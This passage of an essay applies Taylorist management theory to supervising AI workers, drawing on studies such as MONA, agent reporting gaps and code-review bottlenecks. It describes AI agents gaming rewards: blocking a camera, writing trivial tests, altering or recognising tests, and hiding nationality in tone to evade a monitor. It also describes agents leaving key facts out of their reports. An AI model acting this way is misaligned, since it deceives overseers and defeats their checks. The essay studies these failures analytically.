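Loss of skill is the hardest cost to classify as one of motivation or information. A worker who only follows instruction cards gets no practice in planning, however willing he is, so the loss is at least partly an information cost. A better-informed planner would need the worker's skill less often but wouldn't restore it. If Braverman was right, some employers considered the loss a benefit.

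| Cost | Does it remain if the worker is perfectly willing? | Does it remain if the planner knows what the worker knows? | Main cause | How sure is the placement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost local knowledge | Yes | No | Information | High |
| Rigidity | Mostly | Partly, if changing the plan is slow | Information | Moderate: office politics also slowed Burns and Stalker's firms |
| Delay | Yes | Partly, since a new instruction still takes time | Information | Moderate: in Pakistan the monitors' own motives contributed |
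| Concealment | No | No, though the quarrel over pay may go on | Both: an information loss with a motivational cause | High |
| Low effort | No | Yes | Motivation | High on the cause, low on the size |
| Turnover | Much less | Yes | Motivation | Moderate: pay and other jobs matter as well as boredom |
| Loss of skill | Yes | Yes, but it does less harm | Mostly information | Low |
| Planner overload | Yes | Partly, because the planner's time is still limited | Information | High |

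## How humans now plan for AI workers

How much of the planning people keep for themselves partly determines which of these costs return when AI systems do the work. A person can write every subgoal and check each result before assigning the next. The AI system can instead draft a plan for a person to approve or change before work starts. A person can also state only the goal and review the finished result.

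### One software project run three ways

In this invented example, a web shop wants to let customers download their old invoices. Every copy has to show the customer's tax number, but the programmer in charge doesn't know that invoices from before 2019 lack it.

If she writes each subgoal, the first might be to write code that fetches a customer's invoices, which she counts as finished when it returns all 40 invoices of a test customer. The next two are to turn an invoice into a PDF and to add a download button. The AI worker runs into the missing tax number when it makes the PDFs. A worker that leaves the space blank will pass if her test uses only recent invoices. But if the test includes an old invoice, or the worker reports the gap, she can decide what to do before anyone builds the button.

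If the AI drafts the plan, it reads the code and the database first. It might propose six steps, one of which fills in missing tax numbers from customers' current records. She can see that this is wrong for customers whose number has changed, and correct it before the AI writes any code. But this works only if the AI noticed the missing numbers while planning and mentioned them in the plan, and if she read that step carefully.

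If she gives the AI only the goal, it works for a few hours and returns 900 lines of new code. A few of those lines copy the current tax number onto old invoices. She tries the button on three recent invoices, and they look right.

| | She writes each subgoal | She approves a plan | She reviews the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI worker decides | How to pass each test | The steps, if she agrees, and how to do them | The steps, the method and often the tests |
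| When she can step in | After every subgoal | Before the work starts | At the end |
| What she has to read | Many small results | A plan, and later the result | One large result |
| How she could miss the tax number | Her test leaves out old invoices | The plan doesn't mention it | It is somewhere in 900 lines |

### When approval is only a formality

Real systems often mix these arrangements. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) uses published descriptions of AI research systems to record who does each activity and who has authority over it. In AutoResearchClaw, AI agents run the research, and a human researcher decides at set checkpoints whether it continues. The Virtual Lab splits the planning between a human, who sets the objective and can redirect the work with general feedback, and an AI "principal investigator", which directs the other agents.

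An agent's title doesn't settle who decides. A "critic" agent may find a serious fault and still have no authority to stop the work.

A human's right to approve a plan may also give them little control. Zheng and colleagues argue that approval is real only if the person can examine the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and overrule the recommendation. Otherwise it risks becoming a formality, and the person may be blamed for something they couldn't control. Explanations and confidence scores from the AI haven't reliably solved this. Whoever selects the options can also steer the decision without having the right to make it, as Aghion and Tirole's well-informed agent does. For example, the programmer can reject the plan for the invoices, but the AI chose which facts went into it.

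### Training an agent to look one step ahead

A company can use any of these arrangements with a system that its developers have already trained. *MONA*, by a team at Google DeepMind, changes the training instead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns from rewards, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

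*reward now + expected rewards from all later steps*

An agent trained with MONA learns to maximize

*reward now + the overseer's approval*

The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits and approves of the steps because of them.

The simplest of the paper's three tests, Camera Dropbox, shows the difference. An agent on a small grid has to push a box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 at every step. It can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then scoring twice.

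If the honest route takes 10 steps and the cheating one takes 30, the honest route earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the cheating one earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70, so ordinary training favours cheating. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera immediately loses 0.01 and gets no approval, because it doesn't help with the task as the overseer understands it. The second score comes many steps later and doesn't count towards that move, so the overseer doesn't have to recognize the trick or forbid it.

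### Easy tests and coded loan files

The other two tests used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each had only two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set that all had the same answer. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA led to better code despite a lower measured score.

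The researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much. They thought this instruction subtly affected what it learned, so the result is more reliable as a demonstration than as a forecast.

In the loan test, the model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through its tone. Given two applications that differed only in that one came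 from a Welsh woman and the other from an English woman, it described the English woman's finances more doubtfully. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't change its decisions.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They suspect it tended to avoid the subject before this training began, so the monitor probably didn't cause it to hide things.

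In all three tests, both kinds of agent received the same rewards for the same steps and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. This is good evidence that the long horizon caused the cheating. But the researchers designed the tests to make multi-step cheating possible, so the results don't show how often it would happen in ordinary work.

### What the short horizon costs

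*MONA* acknowledges that the method may reduce performance. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved of it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance to learn it. The three tests can't show how large this loss is, because in each of them the extra reward from ordinary training came from cheating. The researchers developed MONA for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for most current ones, whose possible harms they consider limited.

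The method also depends on the overseer's foresight. When the researchers made the approval less accurate in Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which also made it more likely to cheat. Even with very inaccurate approval, they found an intermediate horizon at which the agent did well without cheating. They could check this because they knew what cheating looked like in their own game.

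Basing approval on results can undo its benefit. In a version of the loan test, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each rewritten application, and used the outcome as the approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone, and the tone influenced the copy's decisions. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks useful before its results are known.

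The overseer must also choose how big a step should be. *MONA* recommends the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, as long as the agent couldn't do unacceptable damage within it. That step might be long for a weak agent and quite short for a very capable one. In the programming test, for example, the agent could still have cheated within one step by writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. An agent also still has a reason to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good.

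Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfectly informed overseer with one that learned from examples what to approve. This overseer estimated the chance that an action belonged to honest behaviour and subtracted the chance that it belonged to cheating.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfectly informed overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
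| MONA with an overseer that had learned from examples | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from results the original team released. The last row comes from Heath's best run, which used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. He points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in that row is little evidence of safety. Longer training might have produced a useful agent or brought the cheating back.

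### Rewarding the steps of the work

Process supervision means rewarding an AI system for each step of its work, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. One practical reason to use process supervision is that an agent that takes fifty steps and gets a single reward at the end learns little about which steps helped. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this shortage of feedback a fundamental bottleneck in training agents for long tasks and proposes assigning credit to each step in hindsight.

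Rewarding an agent for each step can make it better at long tasks, but it doesn't shorten the agent's horizon. The agents that cheated in MONA's tests also got a reward for each step. MONA is a stricter form of process supervision. It rules out credit assigned in hindsight, because that credit depends on how a step turned out.

### One long run or several short ones

An AI system can now work on a single task for a day. *Infrathon* (2026) set AI agents to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models, in tasks ranging from single operations to whole systems. On six of the tasks, it compared one long run with the best of two runs half as long and the best of four runs a quarter as long, so that each option used the same total computing time. The long run took 12 hours on the smallest tasks and 24 hours on the others.

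OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three, including the two smallest. In four of the twelve comparisons, the short runs were ahead when they ended but the long run later overtook them, so stopping the comparison early would have given the wrong result.

Cutting work short therefore lowers some models' performance more than others', and the loss may be small or absent on small tasks. But each short run started from scratch, and nobody planned how to build on the one before. A human planner who passes useful results from one subgoal to the next might lose much less. The test also had a clear score, so the agents could tell whether they were making progress without asking anyone.

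### Review at one software company

When AI workers produce more, someone has more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90 per cent of them, according to the company's own labels.

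The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and wrote comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

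People reviewed more changes than before, but the number merged without any human review rose about ninefold. The amount of careful review each person did seems to have barely changed. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The company filled the gap with automated reviewers, which covered 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 per cent. AI-written changes still spent about 20 per cent longer in human review than similar changes by the same developers.

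The share of changes that developers had to undo stayed about the same, and AI-written changes didn't seem to need more fixes soon after they went in. But these measures of quality would miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain, so He and colleagues couldn't tell whether less review had sensibly saved effort or left problems to fix later.

They also couldn't say exactly how much of the extra output AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. Their more cautious estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46 per cent. After AI was adopted, output rose by 44 per cent in code collections that the company had started since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller rise could have been chance. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the larger rise.

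This company was close to ideal for AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, so other companies may see smaller gains. The study is strong evidence that review can become the bottleneck. We can't tell from it whether planning does too, because the records cover how much each developer used AI but not whether they wrote subgoals, approved plans or simply asked for a result.

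### A proposal for delegating to AI

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that the amount of control should depend on the task. They think current systems mostly split up tasks by simple rules of thumb and cope badly with the unexpected. They say delegating also means handing over authority and responsibility, making the limits and the intention clear, and having grounds for trust.

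They list eleven features of a task that a planner should consider. Two of them matter especially for how much a person has to check:

- **Verifiability:** software can check a mathematical proof or some kinds of code, so the planner needs to trust the worker less. Open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision.
- **Reversibility:** a worker can draft an email freely, but sending it or deleting a database calls for tighter control.

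The web shop could let an AI worker write and rewrite the PDF code with little supervision, but should have a person approve any corrected invoices before they go to customers.

Tomašev and colleagues also ask how many AI agents one person can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes. They give no number and expect it to vary with the task. Garicano's formula suggests how quickly that number could shrink as workers get faster. A person who has to check every subgoal, at six minutes each, can keep up with ten workers that each finish one subgoal an hour, but only two if each finishes four.

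The proposal allows fixed checks and a rigid hierarchy for stable work, but recommends bringing in a human whenever a problem arises in uncertain work. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models authority as a matter of degree. In the model, an organization gives more weight to an AI's recommendations as the evidence for them improves.

Bringing in a human when needed works only if the AI worker notices that something is wrong and raises it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that it may not, because AI systems tend to please users and follow instructions. Current systems will usually carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. When work passes through a chain of agents, a small misunderstanding at the start can reach every agent after it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want developers to build agents that stop and question an ambiguous request, even when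 it breaks no rule.

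## Which costs carry over to AI workers

An AI worker has no wages to protect and doesn't get bored, so most of Taylorism's motivation problems should disappear when AI systems carry out the subgoals. The information problems mostly remain, though some get worse because AI workers are fast, and others get milder because AI workers are easy to copy.

| Cost | With a short-horizon AI worker | Reason |
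|---|---|---|
| Lost local knowledge | Weaker | The planner can read a full log, but usually reads a report |
| Delay and planner overload | Stronger | A fast worker meets more exceptions per hour |
| Lessons lost between subgoals | Stronger | The worker may keep no memory |
| Boredom, turnover and fear of rate cuts | Absent | No wages, and nobody to quit |
| Meeting the target but missing its purpose | Present | Training strengthens whatever the measure rewards |
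| Loss of skill | Moves to the planner | She no longer does the work |

### Facts that stay in the log

An AI worker, like a machinist, learns things during a task that its planner doesn't know. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much of this knowledge reaches a supervisor. They had AI agents work on 37 software problems, then asked another AI model 4,799 questions about what had happened. The model answered 92.7 per cent correctly from the full record of the work, but only 52.0 per cent from the agents' reports. In 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, the gap was still 34.8 percentage points at the end.

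In one repair to Django, a widely used web framework, the agent discovered that changing a password could cause an error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. The agent didn't convey this in its progress reports. Xerox's manuals similarly left out the cause of error E053, but Xerox had no recording of the repair to consult. Xu and colleagues could also copy an agent partway through its work and question the copy. The copies answered 93.6 per cent of questions correctly.

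The planner still has to know there is something to ask about, so Jensen and Meckling's problem remains in a milder form. The agents' full on-screen output was nearly four times as long as their reports, and reading all of it raised the score only to 73.6 per cent. Rewriting the reports at the same length, with access to the full record, added only about eight points. The readers in these tests were AI models, so the figures don't measure how much a busy person would recover.

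Planners also have to pass knowledge down to the worker. AI agents bear no grudge, so they provide a cleaner test than a work-to-rule of what happens when instructions are incomplete. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed or blurred parts of agents' instructions. When the goal was missing or vague, task completion fell by 57.2 points, partly because many agents paused to ask. When the constraints were missing or vague, agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. So if a planner forgets to state a limit, the result may look like a success. A machinist with years in the same shop would know many such limits without reading them on a card. *LHAW* (2026), which also removed information from instructions, found that missing context led agents to make systematically wrong assumptions.

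### Five workers instead of fifty

Garicano's formula for the number of workers one planner can support assumed one task an hour. If each worker does *r* tasks an hour, it becomes

*n = 1 / (rhp)*

An AI worker that finishes a task in 6 minutes does ten an hour. If 20 per cent of tasks are exceptions and each takes the planner 6 minutes (0.1 hours), one planner can support 1/(10 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 5 such workers. The same planner could support 50 people doing one task an hour each. To support 50 of the AI workers, she would have to cut exceptions to 2 per cent or answer each one in 36 seconds.

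Even five is optimistic, because in a standard queueing model where each worker stops until it gets an answer, only about 3.6 of the five are working at any moment. Doubling the team to ten raises the number working to just 4.9. Idle AI workers draw no wages, so the queue mainly causes delay. A worker that guesses and carries on may do more harm than one that waits, because in half an hour it can finish five more tasks that depend on the guess.

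Copying helps the planner, though. The fault in the earlier example occurs once in 10,000 tasks and costs $6 of her time each time. Fifty people doing one task an hour and five AI workers doing ten an hour both complete 100,000 tasks in a 2,000-hour year, so the fault costs $60 a year either way. Teaching fifty people the answer saves money only if it costs less than $1.20 per person, but a note that all five AI workers can read saves money if it costs less than $60, which buys an hour of her time. The planner should therefore give AI workers more of the knowledge than she would give workers in a human factory, provided they apply the notes correctly.

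### What one subgoal teaches the next

Kaizen depends on people remembering what went wrong last time. An AI worker that starts each subgoal with no memory of earlier ones can run into the same fault every day without improving anything, unless somebody records the fault.

For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The developers only sometimes put lessons into shared files that guided later tasks, whereas at Toyota a successful improvement became the standard that everyone had to follow.

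A short horizon makes this harder, because a worker rewarded only for the current subgoal has no reason to write a good note for the next one. The planner has to make the note part of the subgoal or give approval for the note itself. She should also read it, because a worker can hide information in a note to itself, as the model in *MONA*'s loan test did.

Smaller subgoals mean more handovers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that dividing work too finely creates unnecessary coordination, while dividing it too little leaves pieces too complex for the worker. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, compared several arrangements using commercial AI models. A single agent succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A chain of agents that planned, solved, reviewed and combined the work succeeded in ten of 12. Agents that shared one record of the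 evidence also succeeded every time and did slightly better work, but they spent much more effort on coordination. Twelve runs are too few to prove much. Liu also points out that an error in a shared record can become every agent's starting point.

### Boredom goes, but gaming the target stays

AI workers won't quit out of boredom, so a company doesn't need anything like Ford's five-dollar day to keep them. They also have no piece rate to protect by working slowly, and no one has shown that they resent being timed.

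AI workers can still meet a target while missing its purpose, as the model in *MONA*'s programming test did. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Developers have reported that some coding systems recognize a particular test and return the expected answer, or alter the test, instead of solving the problem.

The result resembles a machinist gaming his piece rate, but the cause is different. The machinist wants money and will behave differently if his pay changes, as the cutters in Sialkot did. An AI system may game a test simply because that behaviour scored well in training, even if the planner never rewarded it. A bonus won't fix this, so the planner needs a better test or a system that its developers have trained differently.

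AI workers' lack of ordinary motivation also weakens the economic case for delegation. If an AI worker searches equally hard whoever decides, Aghion and Tirole's reason for letting the worker decide no longer applies. The planner still has reasons to delegate, because she may be too slow to answer questions or unable to understand what the worker has found. These reasons are strongest for decisions such as how to write the web shop's PDF code, where the worker would often have questions and its aims are unlikely to conflict with hers.

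An AI worker's effort isn't necessarily fixed. A planner can get a system to search more by paying for more computing time. But if developers reward a system only for proposals that a supervisor accepts, it might learn not to look for the kind that supervisors usually reject.

### Planners who no longer do the work

Taylor had run a lathe before he planned other people's work. Someone who starts her career by supervising AI workers may never have done the work she plans, and an experienced planner may forget how to do it.

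In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the system and take over when it failed. Operators need more skill than usual when something goes wrong, but skills fade without practice, and operators learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have the same skills.

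Operators also lose track of what is happening. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone taking over in an emergency has no time for that. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, so watching isn't enough to stay informed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

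Recent experiments support part of her argument. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers use an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the work. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. Within that group, developers who used the assistant in ways that kept them thinking, such as asking for explanations, scored much better than those who didn't. But they chose how to use it, so they may already have been keener to learn.

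*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in sessions of about 15 minutes. In the second experiment, people who had used an AI assistant for fraction problems and then lost it solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for people who had never had it. The loss was concentrated among those who had mostly asked the assistant for answers. The effect was small and involved schoolwork with nothing at stake, so it is weak evidence about a professional's skills after years of practice.

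The evidence on whether experienced professionals lose skill when they work with AI is mixed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a Polish study of 19 doctors who examined some patients with AI and others without. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. But the two groups of patients differed, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a single centre over three years and found no decline in adenoma detection in examinations without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that the field evidence for this kind of skill loss is still limited.

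None of these studies tested planning. The closest evidence is from interviews with recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), which suggest that relying on AI can erode the skill of deciding what to delegate. As one remedy, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A planner could likewise complete some of the subgoals herself. In online discussions that Park and colleagues collected, one developer still wrote the code for difficult design decisions, partly because doing so forced the developer to understand what the agent was building.

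### Which remedies fit

Toyota's cord suits a short-horizon worker well, because the worker only has to notice that the current subgoal isn't going as the planner expected, then stop and report it. The planner, like Toyota's team leaders, needs spare time.

However, the worker must not lose its reward for stopping. *AM-Bench* counts a run that pauses to ask a question as uncompleted. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but developers who rewarded only completed tasks would teach a system to guess. Taylor's machinist faced the same pressure because his bonus was at stake.

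An AI worker can also propose a better standard method and test it on a copy of the task, while the planner keeps the right to decide whether later workers use it. The proposal has to earn approval when the worker makes it, because the worker gains nothing from the later improvement.

Mission command is harder to apply. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) contrasts Taylorism with management by delegation, in which managers state goals and constraints and leave the method to others, and presents AI as a way to manage like this. A planner can delegate this way within one subgoal. But the company commander who sent his platoons to the ford understood the battalion's wider aim and changed the subgoal itself to serve it. By design, short-horizon training doesn't reward the worker for serving that aim.

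The planner can still explain the purpose of a task. A worker that knows customers need their invoices for tax records is more likely to see that a missing tax number matters. But if other training has already taught the system to pursue distant results, the explanation may also help it work out how to get past later checks. A cautious compromise is to explain the purpose, let the worker choose the method, and require it to stop when the subgoal no longer serves that purpose. The drawback is that the worker may miss its chance to act while it waits for instructions, as the company commander would have by waiting for new orders while the enemy crossed the river.

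### Whether the costs are worth paying

The best argument for accepting these costs is that one serious failure could outweigh many small savings. Suppose letting AI workers plan for themselves saves $20 a task but occasionally leads to $1 million of damage. This saves money overall only if the damage occurs less than once in 50,000 tasks. Five workers each doing ten tasks an hour would reach that number in 1,000 hours, about half a working year. Nobody knows how often such failures would happen. A planner can also reduce many of the information costs with better logs and more reviewers, but she may not discover a worker's harmful strategy until it has succeeded.

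Competition could still erode the arrangement. A company sees the savings from looser control every day, but it may never learn which disasters tighter control prevented. A rival that lets its AI workers handle their own exceptions can have more than five per planner. If something goes wrong, customers or strangers may bear much of the damage.

The people in charge could gradually lose most of their real authority while keeping their formal authority, without anyone deciding to give up control. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review failed to keep up with output. Some of the developers in Park and colleagues' online sample wrote plans detailed enough for agents to run "for days without interruption", and some had one agent review another's work.

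Competition can favour tight control. Toyota kept the cord because it believed that stopping the line saved money in the end. Companies are most likely to keep humans in charge of planning where failures are frequent enough to notice and expensive for the company itself. They seem much less likely to do so to prevent rare disasters, which are the main reason for the arrangement, unless laws or liability make every competitor bear the cost.

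### Where the analogy fails

A planner of AI workers can test a method much faster than Taylor could, because she can run the same subgoal from the same starting point under two sets of instructions, as many times as her budget allows. Trist and colleagues had to find two similar coal faces to compare two ways of organizing miners.

Using copies of one AI model as workers also reduces variety. Taylor's observers could choose the best of the fifty ways that different men had found to do a job. Five copies are likely to work in similar ways and make the same mistakes, so adding workers may not produce a better method or catch an error. When Liu simulated agents debating in ordinary language, a single agent was the most efficient.

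The biggest difference may be in who knows more. Taylor thought planners should choose the method because workers couldn't understand the science behind it. An AI worker may know more than its human planner about programming, law or statistics, and it also sees the facts that come up during the task. The planner's only advantage may then be knowing what people want from the project and which risks they will accept. That is a good reason for the planner to choose the subgoals and judge the results, but a poor reason to write out every step.
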